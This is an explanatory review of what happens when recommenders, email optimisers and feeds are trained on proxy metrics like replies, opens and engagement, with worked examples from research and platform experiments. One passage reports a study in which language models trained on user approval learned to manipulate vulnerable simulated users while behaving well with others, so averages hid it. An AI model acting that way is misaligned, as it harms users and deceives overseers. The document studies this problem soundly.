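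In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that designers can create this incentive by accident. They built a simple game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A learner that maximises only its current reward should never cooperate, and the basic learners almost never did. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many now cooperated, although each learner's reward still covered only one round, because the selection favoured learners whose earlier moves had raised their later rewards.

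A company that runs several email optimisers and keeps whichever gets the most replies after three months is selecting in a similar way. In a toy news recommender, Krueger and colleagues found that selecting among learners made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. They built the simulation so that articles changed people's interests, so the result doesn't show how strongly real news does this. Moving the learners between environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier moves, largely fixed the problem in the simple game but did not work in the recommender.

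*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short-sighted recommender with one that planned ahead. The planner got more engagement from simulated users, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers scored the same choices by users' initial preferences, the planner got −0.08 and the short-sighted system 1.99. Both systems moved users towards tastes that made them more predictable, but the planner moved them further. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement, and they warn that real people may behave differently.

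Later studies had similar results, though also in simulation. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) found that a standard learning algorithm could learn to shift simulated users' tastes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users even when these were only 2% of the total, and they behaved well with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily hide the manipulation.

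It is also hard to say which changes in people's preferences are wrong. A job seeker who had no interest in coaching might come to want it after reading honest emails about what it involves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences an AI system can change, so the same action may look good by a person's old preferences and bad by the new ones. It compares eight definitions of what the system should aim for and finds that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

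Rewarding long-term results helps keep a system from committing too early, and some platforms already do it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that such rewards improved engagement and retention at Pinterest. But if the long-term result is still engagement, a system that plans towards it has more to gain from changing its users.

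### When the real outcome starts to fall

In the emails-per-week example, the value to recipients rose and then fell. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. In reinforcement learning, an agent uses rewards to learn a *policy*, a rule for choosing its actions. The researchers gave each environment a true reward and a set of imperfect proxies, then optimised each proxy with increasing force. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell.

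Geometry can explain why pursuing a proxy may at first increase the true reward and later lower it. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a flat-sided shape, and each reward increases fastest in one direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the shape increases both. When the path reaches a wall, it has to follow the wall in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

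An email with room for 12 lines shows the same effect. Suppose a unit of help takes two lines and a unit of intrigue takes one. Each unit brings one reply, but a unit of help is worth 1 to the recipient and a unit of intrigue is worth −0.5.

| Email | Help | Intrigue | Replies | Value to recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Just full | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Some help replaced | 2 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
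| Most replies | 0 | 12 | 12 | −6 |

While the email has room, the fastest way to gain replies is to add help and intrigue equally, which also benefits the recipient. Once the email is full, the only way to gain more replies is to replace help with intrigue. Each unit of help removed makes room for two units of intrigue, and this swap adds one reply but leaves the recipient worse off by 2.

Karwowski and colleagues propose an early-stopping rule. The designer estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the email example, θ is about 72° and the threshold is 1.34. The gain is 1.41 while the email is filling up and 0.45 afterwards, so training stops when the email is full, at a value of 2. But if the designer wrongly believed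 the angle was at most 15°, the threshold would be 0.37 and training would continue until the value fell to −6.

With a correct bound, the rule prevented the fall in every experiment. It also gave up 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment, because it stops as soon as any plausible true reward might fall. Even the email with a value of 2 is far from the best one, which would have six units of help and no intrigue, for a value of 6.

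The 19.3% figure comes from randomly generated rewards in small environments, so it is not an estimate for email. The experiments are more useful for understanding what makes a fall worse. Falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and very slightly smaller for short-sighted agents.

The Meta team saw a similar pattern when it asked the language model to refine its emails repeatedly, guided by the ranking model. After one round, a separate ranking model, trained on different experiments, scored the emails 0.36 higher than the originals. After three rounds, the gain was only 0.16, although the guiding model's own score had barely changed. The team therefore used a single round.

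### What an adaptive design does better

A fixed test keeps sending the weaker versions until it ends, so a test with many weak versions loses many responses. Lee and colleagues simulated a test of 40 emails on 100,000 recipients, using open rates from their trial. An even split and Thompson sampling both always found an email that beat the best human-written one. But regret per recipient was 44% of the average human-written email's open rate with the even split and 16% with Thompson sampling.

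Adaptive designs can also give more precise estimates than splitting people evenly between the options. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) shows this for a two-stage design that uses a pilot, if large enough, to decide where more data would be most informative. Seeking precision conflicts with earning the most reward during the test, because estimating every option precisely requires giving some people the worse ones.

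The case for adapting is strongest when the reward is close to the target outcome. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* argues that the case for using Thompson sampling in medicine is at least as strong as the case for using it to earn advertising revenue, since it moves patients towards the better treatment during the trial. The coaching service could benefit in the same way. If it waited for the sessions from its first 400 emails and rewarded useful replies instead of all replies, the same algorithm would use version A for roughly 85% of the next emails.

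## What happened when email and notification senders optimised for response?

Real senders use tricks much like the coaching service's "Re: your application". In *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations during the 2020 US election cycle and measured how often senders used six tactics to get people to open them.

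Three of the tactics deceive people through the way an inbox displays messages. For example, a sender can format the "From:" field so that an email looks like part of an ongoing conversation. The median active sender used these deceptive tactics 5% of the time. The other three, which include sensational clickbait, rely on curiosity or pressure and aren't directly deceptive. The median active sender used them 37% of the time.

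MediaPost's *Political Email Campaigns Use 'Devious' Fundraising Tactics, Princeton Study Finds* gives examples from an earlier version of the study, including the subject line "(no!) Mark Kelly SLANDERED!", urgent words such as "deadline", and emails that hid the sender's identity until opened. The research institute GESIS reports in *New research project reveals manipulative practices in political emails* that this version covered about 100,000 emails and that the median sender used at least one of the six tactics 43% of the time.

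Mathur and colleagues collected emails from different locations in the US to find out whether senders were testing these tactics. A researcher with several addresses on a mailing list can see test versions that a single subscriber would miss. The team concluded from these emails that senders refine the tactics through A/B testing. The Week's *'Do not ignore'* reports a similar account from India Thorogood, who led the Labour Party's membership mobilisation for the 2019 UK election. She said it was common to send up to four versions of an email, with small changes to the language or images. Analysts then studied figures such as open rates and reading times.

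The study does not measure harm to donors, because outsiders who collect a campaign's emails can't see how many people opened each version, who gave money or who later regretted it. Mathur and colleagues argue that the tactics undermine voters' autonomy and welfare, particularly for people with low digital literacy, but they did not measure this effect. The study is good evidence that manipulative emails are common and that senders test them, but weaker evidence that testing made them common, since a copywriter can think of a false deadline without data.

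### Many more opens, few more purchases

Measuring what happens after someone opens a message requires access to the sender's own records. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026) had that access for an 11-month randomised trial, reported in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*. All three work for Aampe, which sells the messaging software they tested, so they had an interest in a good result.

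The trial took place on a delivery app and covered about 8.8 million people who had not used it for some time. Aampe's software chose the content, timing and channel of messages for a random 90% of them. The other 10% got the app's usual messages. For the first four months, marketers supplied new content and adjusted the strategy. For the last seven, the software worked unattended from a fixed library of content, though it continued to learn. These are the increases over the usual messages:

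| Days per user with… | Managed phase | Unattended phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App opened from a notification | +65.3% | +57% |
| Any positive engagement | +2.8% | +2.4% |
| A sign of intent to buy | +0.3% | +0.2% |
| A purchase | +0.3% | +0.2% |

The margin of error for purchases was ±0.24 percentage points in the managed phase and ±0.27 in the unattended phase. So the software probably raised purchases slightly while marketers were helping it, but it may have had no effect when it ran unattended.

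The software's choices raised opens a lot but purchases very little, and there is no good evidence that they ever reduced purchases. With version B of the coaching email, by contrast, useful replies fell while total replies rose. Someone who sees only the 65.3% figure could greatly overestimate what the software is worth.

Part of the gap comes from the percentages having different baselines. Suppose a hypothetical group of users on the usual messages has 1,000 active days, of which 50 include an open from a notification and 200 include a purchase. With the increases from the managed phase, the group would have about 83 days with a notification open, 1,028 active days and 200.6 days with a purchase. The software would have produced about 33 extra days with an open and less than one extra day with a purchase.

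Even a 0.3% gain may be worthwhile for a company with millions of orders. In one product category important to the business, days with a purchase rose by 1.2%, and Jeunen and colleagues found that the value of sales rose in proportion to purchases. But they do not report how many people turned off notifications or deleted the app, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the notifications annoyed people.

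The software's advantage on every measure grew while marketers managed it, stayed level for about four months once it ran unattended, and then declined. Jeunen and colleagues conclude that marketers add something the software cannot supply alone. That may be right, but recipients had also seen more of the messages by the unattended phase, which could explain the decline. A trial that ran managed and unattended groups at the same time would have separated the two explanations.

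### How the software scored its messages

Aampe's software did not simply maximise opens. An earlier paper by the company, Abboud, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences*, explains how it builds a reward out of many recorded events. Each type of event e gets a weight:

w(e) = ln( P(e | goal) / P(e | no goal) )

Suppose the goal is an order, and 60% of people who ordered had looked at a restaurant's page shortly beforehand, compared with 20% of people who did not order. A page view then has a weight of ln(60/20), or about 1.10. If 15% of those who ordered and 10% of those who did not had opened a notification, an open has a weight of ln(15/10), or about 0.41. Events also count for more if they happen close to the time of the message.

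The software then estimates how much the message changed a user's score. It takes the change in the score after the message and subtracts the change over the same period among similar users who did not get it. If the score rises from 4 to 7 for the recipient and from 4 to 6 for the others, the estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1. Thompson sampling uses these estimates to choose later messages.

The subtraction improves on counting clicks because it gives no credit for activity that would have happened anyway. But it shows only that the message caused the events, not that the events will cause an order. The weights are based on how events and orders occur together in ordinary use, as errors and loyalty did in Office 365. Hungry people look at restaurant pages and then order food, but a message that persuades someone who isn't hungry to look at the same page scores the same 1.10. This could explain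 why Aampe's software increased opens much more than purchases, although the trial did not test this explanation.

Abboud and colleagues found a similar pattern in a three-week experiment with 6.4 million users of a ride and food delivery app. For one of the app's features, the share of users who showed interest rose by 1.30 to 1.44 percentage points, but the share who completed a transaction rose by only 0.07 to 0.13 points. Sales results were better for two other features, with sales value rising by 14% to 23% for one and 25% to 43% for the other. These estimates are less reliable than a plain comparison of random groups, because the researchers matched people who had received at least one message with people in the control group who had not, and because the treated users' notifications came on top of the standard ones.

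### People who would have come anyway

A system can also get more opens by writing to the people who need its messages least. Frequent users of an app are likely to tap its notifications, but many would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) noticed this when Instagram used predicted clicks to decide who got a daily digest.

This explanation is less convincing for the delivery app, since everyone in that trial had been inactive for a while, but it may still account for some of the gap. In the invented example, there were 33 extra days with a notification open but only 28 extra active days, so the user would have been active anyway on about five of those 33 days. If notification opens had started at 100 days instead of 50, the same percentages would imply 65 extra days with an open and still only 28 extra active days. Jeunen and colleagues publish relative increases without the starting numbers,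 so either case is possible.

When Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, tested a new system for choosing notifications, clicks rose more than use of the app. According to *HGenPush* (2026), an early version increased the click-through rate by 0.998%, the number of daily users by 0.126% and time spent in the app by 0.095%. Compared with a version that learned only from clicks, one that learned from how people watched the videos increased the rate at which people played a video to the end by 0.90% and the rate at which they forwarded it by 7.57%. These are all still measures of engagement, but finishing or forwarding a video depends on what people thought of it after clicking.

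### When purchases are too rare to learn from

If opens and clicks exaggerate success, senders could reward purchases directly, but purchases are rare. In *Decision Making Problems with Funnel Structure*, Xu, Meisami and Tewari (2020) studied 39.5 million marketing emails sent to 5.6 million people. Recipients opened about 10% of the emails, clicked on a link in 0.4% and made a purchase after 0.01%.

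These figures form a funnel, in which each step depends on the one before:

P(purchase) = P(open) × P(click | open) × P(purchase | click) = 10% × 4% × 2.5% = 0.01%

As with the replies to version B, opens can rise while purchases fall if the extra opens come from people who are less likely to buy.

Xu and colleagues used the records to build a simulation in which a learning system chooses one of six times of day to send each email. The simulation then draws a result from real emails sent in the same block of hours to people with similar histories. The table shows the gain or loss per 10,000 emails, compared with random send times, for three of the five systems they tested.

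| What the system did | Purchases | Clicks | Opens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from purchases alone | +0.041 | +3.9 | +24.6 |
| Learned from the average of opens, clicks and purchases | +0.042 | +6.6 | +47.0 |
| Modelled each step and chose by predicted purchases | +0.063 | +0.8 | −18.1 |

The third system produced the most purchases, but it got almost no extra clicks and fewer opens than random timing. A company that judged the three systems by opens or clicks would have picked the second and ranked the third last. But the second system also did slightly better on purchases than the first, which learned from purchases alone. Only about one email in 10,000 led to a purchase, so a system that ignores opens and clicks has very little to learn from. The third system used opens and clicks as evidence about who would buy, but did not count them as successes.

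The simulation shows how this can happen, but it is weaker evidence of how often it does. The third system's advantage over the second is about two purchases per million emails. The dataset contains only about 4,000 purchases, spread across many combinations of send time and recipient history. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may be unreliable where observations are few. A closely related version of their own method gained only 0.011 purchases, the least of the five.

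### Sending less

For more than a year, Facebook tested a filter that let through only notifications judged relevant. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results from a 2022 account by Meta's analytics team. People with the filter at first spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year they spent more. This is a *sign reversal*, in which a change has opposite effects on a metric in the short run and the long run.

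A test of ordinary length would probably have led Facebook to reject the filter, and a system rewarded for each day's usage would have gone back to sending the extra notifications. Usage may have recovered because people pay more attention to notifications when most of them are worth opening. The summary does not include the size of either effect, so it is hard to judge how much Facebook would have lost by stopping early. The increase in time spent on Facebook also does not show that people were better off.

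Other effects shrink without changing direction. Sigerson and colleagues also describe a Pinterest experiment with badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new. The badges initially increased daily users by 7%, but the effect later fell to 2.5%. Pinterest would have overestimated the benefit if it had relied on the early data.

Groupon, which sells discount deals, reduced its email volume by 66% in a year, a much larger cut than Facebook's filter made. Ernesto Martín Rodés, the vice-president responsible for its customer messaging, writes on the company's careers site that Groupon used to make up for irrelevant messages by sending more of them, which made the average message even less relevant. He reports that the email channel is now growing.

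His best evidence is a 47-day A/B test in the UK, in which people who got fewer, better-chosen messages generated more gross profit per message and clicked at higher rates. But profit per message can rise even when total profit falls. Suppose ten emails a week to one group earn £10, and the best four would earn £7 on their own. Sending only those four raises profit per email from £1 to £1.75 but lowers total profit by £3 a week.

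Groupon also cut messages to new subscribers by over 80% in their first weeks. Unsubscribe rates fell, and those who did unsubscribe stayed about 50% longer. Part of that delay could be because emails arrived more slowly. Someone who unsubscribes after twenty emails will stay two weeks at ten emails a week, but ten weeks at two a week. Even so, subscribers get fewer emails, and Groupon has more time to send them something useful.

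Martín Rodés says revenue held after this cut, though he also writes that reducing volume "hurts revenue in the quarter you do it". He made the wider cut without a parallel test, while Groupon was replacing its customer data system and rebuilding its campaigns. The growth is consistent with his view that less email is better for business, but the other changes could also have caused it.

### Messages that helped

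Messaging software can learn from responses without wearing people out. Aampe tested its software for two months on a tax-filing app with 6.4 million users, comparing it with the app's usual messages. The software's reward favoured messages that led people to file earlier. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2025) reports that the software's messages led to 21% fewer unsubscribes than the usual ones, after adjusting for how many messages people got. More people also filed their tax returns in the weeks before the deadline.

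By the deadline, the two groups' filing rates had converged, so the messages seem to have changed when people filed, not whether they did. Filing early is still useful to someone who would otherwise have rushed, and it spread out the company's workload. It is less clear why unsubscribes fell. Jeunen and Wheeler say the fall did not come from sending fewer messages, but elsewhere they credit the software with getting more engagement from "fewer total interventions". As in the delivery trial, the evidence comes from the vendor, though it does include unsubscribes, a direct measure of people's wish to stop hearing from the sender.

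Sending more email sometimes improves retention. In *Does Customer Email Engagement Improve Profitability?*, Wang, Lu and Shi (2022) analysed an experiment at a US car wash chain whose subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for unlimited washes. All 4,077 participants had recently joined and got two emails in the first month. A random 60% then got two more, half a month apart, and the rest got no more. The chain did not use a learning system to choose the emails, so the experiment tests the effect of extra messages, not optimisation.

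Five months after the extra emails began, retention was 7.4 percentage points higher in the group that got them. Those who stayed also used the car wash 7.0% more often, which makes it less likely that the emails merely kept people paying for something they had forgotten. The increase in washes was 9.3% in the month of the extra emails and 5.2% in the last two months of the study. The first extra email had a stronger effect than the second, which suggests a long series would bring diminishing returns.

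Higher retention sounds like a sound target for a subscription company, but every wash costs the chain money. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect on profit over a customer's whole subscription. Take frequent users on the cheapest plan, who pay about $7.50 per half-month and cost $3.48 per wash:

| | Without extra emails | With extra emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of leaving per half-month | 2.89% | 1.94% |
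| Expected half-months as a subscriber | 34.6 | 51.5 |
| Washes per half-month | 2.40 | 2.89 |
| Total fees | $260 | $387 |
| Total cost of washes | $289 | $518 |
| Profit | −$29 | −$132 |

The expected length of a subscription is 1 divided by the chance of leaving in each period. These customers were already unprofitable, and the emails made them stay longer and wash their cars more often, so the company lost another $102 on each. For infrequent users on the most expensive plan, the same calculation gives a gain of about $145.

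The estimates assume that behaviour seen over five months will continue indefinitely. For the other four groups of subscribers, they are too uncertain to tell a gain from a loss. Wang and colleagues recommend sending the extra emails only to the groups with an estimated gain. Frequent users on the cheapest plan would then no longer get reminders that, judging by their behaviour, had helped them get more for their money.

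## What happened when search engines and feeds optimised for clicks?

Microsoft once ran an experiment on its search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave people very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads looked relevant beside such bad results.

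Bing's executives had set long-term goals that included revenue per search and query share, which is Bing's share of all web searches. Many teams had incentives to raise them. A bandit rewarded for queries or revenue would have kept the bug, because it raised both. Kohavi and colleagues regard these gains as short-lived, since people would eventually prefer a competitor.

### Why Bing counts sessions

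To find a safer measure, the Bing team split the number of queries into factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, or 20,000 queries in total. A bug then makes them search 2.25 times per session and puts them off slightly, so they have 9.8 sessions each. They now make 22,050 queries a month, 10% more than before. But if 100 of them eventually switch to another search engine and the rest have only 8 sessions a month, the total drops to 16,200, 19% below where it started.

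The number of users isn't useful for comparing versions in an A/B test, because the test's design fixes how many people see each one. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. Ideally, Bing would minimise the number of queries per completed task, but it can't easily tell where one task ends and the next begins.

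That leaves sessions per user, which Bing made a key part of its overall evaluation criterion (OEC) because satisfied people should come back more often. Bing still wants more revenue, but not if it reduces sessions per user. Kohavi and colleagues also assume that a better search engine will attract more users, but they cannot check this assumption with an A/B test.

### A search engine made worse on purpose

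In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) tested whether people come back less when search results get worse. For 47 days in early 2011, they gave about half of 2.2 million users of a large US search engine an older, inferior ranking algorithm. For the query "yahoo email", the usual algorithm put the right page first, while the older one put Yahoo's home page first, followed by pages from eHow and Wikipedia.

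On the first day, users with the worse results made 3.66 different queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the control group. Their sessions per user also rose for three days, then gradually fell. The difference in sessions became statistically significant only after almost two weeks, so the early rise may have been chance, and a team watching only sessions per user would have had no clear warning until then.

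Another measure, the query success rate, dropped as soon as the ranking got worse. Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds. A click followed by a quick return to the results page does not count, so this measure is harder to inflate than clicks alone.

Over the whole experiment, people with the worse ranking were active on 4.500 days on average, 0.3% fewer than the control group's 4.515. There was no sign that more people had left for good. One reason for the small effect is that most people look only at the top three results, which were often the same in both groups.

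The researchers therefore looked for people who had seen much worse results. They found about 450 queries for which the older algorithm's top three were far less relevant, and picked out roughly 5,000 users in each group who first made one of these queries after the third week. Sessions per user in the treated group soon fell by 5%, and at worst by 20%. These figures are less reliable than the main comparison, because the researchers defined the group after the experiment ended. They also tried several definitions of a badly affected query and reported results for only one.

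Click-through rate in this group fell for a week and then recovered to about the same level as in the control group, although the ranking was still just as bad. People had switched to easier queries. Searches for a particular website, such as "facebook", rose from about 40% of their queries to as much as 64%. Almost any search engine can handle those, so clicks no longer gave much evidence of how well this one handled harder queries.

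### Clickbait after two years

In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and began to include watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that watch time turned out to have a similar weakness. When YouTube lowered the rank of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group.

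In one experiment, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users, most importantly the penalties for clickbait and for pages stuffed with ads. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users.

Both cases are sign reversals, like the one that followed Facebook's notification filter, and in both a two-week test would probably have favoured the clickbait. The evidence is second-hand. The YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in a business book, and the Facebook figures from leaked documents and a journalist's book. Cunningham and colleagues don't give margins of error or the size of either later effect. Books are also more likely to include stories with a twist, so we can't tell from these cases how common such reversals are.

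The Facebook experiment may understate the effect of the quality terms, since it measured only how readers reacted. Publishers write for the feed that most people see, and that feed still penalised clickbait. If Facebook had removed the penalty for everybody, publishers would have had a reason to produce more of it.

### What engagement ranking does well

A platform that ignored engagement altogether would probably lose users. Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently use a platform more in the long run than people with chronological feeds. In a 2020 experiment, people who got a mostly chronological feed for three months spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

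Those experiments compared chronological order with each platform's full ranking system, which includes quality terms as well as predicted engagement, so they don't show that a feed ranked purely by engagement would do as well as the full system. Quality terms may explain why the chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

Worse material often gets more engagement. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* compared posts by the same user on seven social media platforms. On all seven, posts that linked to lower-quality news sources got more engagement than posts that linked to better ones. Because the comparison was within each user's posts, the difference can't be explained by popular users sharing worse news. But the platforms' algorithms may have shown the low-quality links to more people,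 so we can't tell how much of the difference came from readers' own reactions.

A platform that studies only the posts in its feed can also wrongly conclude that engagement and quality are in conflict. Suppose the two are unrelated, so that all four combinations of high or low engagement and high or low quality are equally common. If the feed shows only the posts that are high on at least one of the two, all of its low-engagement posts will have high quality, compared with half of its high-engagement posts. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem, though many of the platform staff they consulted still believed that the conflict was real and large.

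### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers need another measure to compare with clicks before they can tell whether clicks show what people want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people directly. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as retweets, replies and time spent looking at a tweet.

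Participants then saw both sets of tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, how it made them feel and what emotions its author was expressing. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological tweets, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets' scores.

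| Measure | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

Twitter's A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. But judged by what users said they wanted, the algorithm was only slightly better than chronological order overall, and worse for political tweets. So the audit is evidence that the algorithm chose political tweets badly, but not that users would have preferred to be without it.

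A taste for angry accounts does not fully explain why the algorithm's feed was angrier, because the chronological tweets from accounts people follow would then have been just as angry. But the two sets of tweets are not fully independent, since people may follow an account because the algorithm once showed it to them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covers only one moment in time.

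### Replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others. The researchers used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts.

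The type of engagement seemed to matter. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. One explanation is that people often reply to disagree. As with the coaching service's reply rate, an algorithm that counts replies treats an angry objection the same as a thank-you.

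Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If replies had 27 times the weight of a like and every other kind of engagement had the same weight as a like, replies would account for about two thirds of the total score (27 × 6.8 = 184, compared with 93 for everything else).

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more of the same, creating a feedback loop. They have not tested this explanation with an experiment. Their data on individual behaviour cover 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and probably only about 65 of those acts were replies. Some people may also enjoy arguing, even with a post that offends their values.

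### Long sessions that viewers regret

People can choose to keep watching and still wish they had stopped. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan built a mathematical model of this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In the model, users have an impulsive mode and a rational mode, and the platform tries to benefit them but can see only what they do.

In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier restate the model in a simple form. Let q be the probability that a viewer in the rational mode continues to the next video, and p the probability that a viewer in the impulsive mode does. On average, the viewer watches 1/(1 − q) worthwhile videos and p/(1 − p) videos on impulse. Suppose a worthwhile video is worth 3 to the viewer, an impulse video is worth nothing, and the viewer could get 1 by spending the same time on something else. The net value is then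 2 for each worthwhile video and −1 for each impulse video.

| q | p | Worthwhile videos | Impulse videos | Total videos | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 50% | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 75% | 80% | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 75% | 90% | 4 | 9 | 13 | −1 |
| 90% | 50% | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |

In the first three rows, the videos become harder to stop watching but no better, so the viewer watches more and benefits less. In the third row, the sessions have become worse than not watching at all, so a viewer who thinks about it beforehand will quit the platform, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey", and viewing will drop to zero. In the last row, the session is longer than in the first because the videos are better. A platform that knows only that viewing has gone up cannot tell whether its videos have become better or just harder to stop watching.

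The sudden exit depends on the assumption that viewers can calmly judge what a typical session is worth to them and leave if that is too little. If real viewers find it harder to leave, the platform may not get even this late warning.

### Items that a few people love

Engagement can mislead even when people always choose what is best for them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly recommends two items to a user, who picks one or neither. Engagement measures only whether the user picks something. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody, apart from some random variation, while picking neither is worth 0 on average. Niche items are worth −1 to most people but enough to a few fans that their average value is also 0. If one person in 1,000 is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to that person.

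When the platform shows two popular items, users pick one about 84% of the time. Fans of niche items pick something almost 100% of the time when shown the items they love, but they are so rare that this raises the average over all users by less than 0.02 percentage points. To find these fans, the platform has to show niche items to everybody, and other users then pick something only about 76% of the time. If fans are rare enough, a platform can therefore maximise engagement by never showing niche items.

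Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that shows one item of each kind until a user's choices suggest they are not a fan. For a fairly patient platform, which gives each round 1% less weight than the one before, the second policy lowers engagement by 0.12% but raises the total benefit to users by 53.4%.

The large benefit depends on assuming that the fewer fans an item has, the more they love it. If a niche item were worth 100 instead of 999 to one person in 1,000, total benefit would rise by only about 5%. The researchers also tried niche items whose value varied more smoothly between people, and the conflict with engagement appeared only when few enough people liked the items. More generally, a click records that someone wanted an item, but not how much they wanted it.

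### When creators respond

Those two models treat the available content as fixed, but creators can change what they make once they know what the platform rewards. In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, each creator decides how much to invest in quality and how much to use tricks such as clickbait. In one version:

- engagement = quality + tricks
- value to the reader = quality − tricks/t + α
- cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

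Here t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, α is the value of content that took no effort, and γ is less than 1, so tricks take less effort than quality. The creator gains 1 if the platform shows their item to the reader. The platform shows whichever item would get the most engagement, as long as the reader would find it worth reading.

Suppose tricks take no effort (γ = 0) and both t and α are 1. A creator who puts 1 unit of effort into quality can add 2 units of tricks before readers lose interest. Engagement is then 3, and the value to the reader is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Other creators may put less effort into quality, but they too will add tricks until the value is 0. If the platform recommended items at random instead, creators would gain nothing from quality or tricks, so they would make content with neither, which has a value of 1 to the reader. So in this model, readers do better with random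 recommendations than with engagement ranking.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all readers have the same tolerance and effortless content has positive value. If effortless content has zero or negative value, readers get zero either way. They also found that when there are two types of reader, engagement ranking is better than random choice in some cases and worse in others.

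Immorlica and colleagues also found that making tricks harder to produce can reduce quality. If γ rises to 0.5, a creator who puts in 1 unit of effort can produce only 1/3 of a unit of quality and 4/3 of tricks. They therefore suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. But the reader's value in this example is still 1/3 − 4/3 + 1 = 0. The higher quality when tricks take no effort only offsets the harm from more tricks, so it is a poor argument for making tricks easier.

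Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because it leads creators to put so little effort into quality. The proof requires many types of reader with clearly different tolerances, and the result does not hold if all readers are the same.

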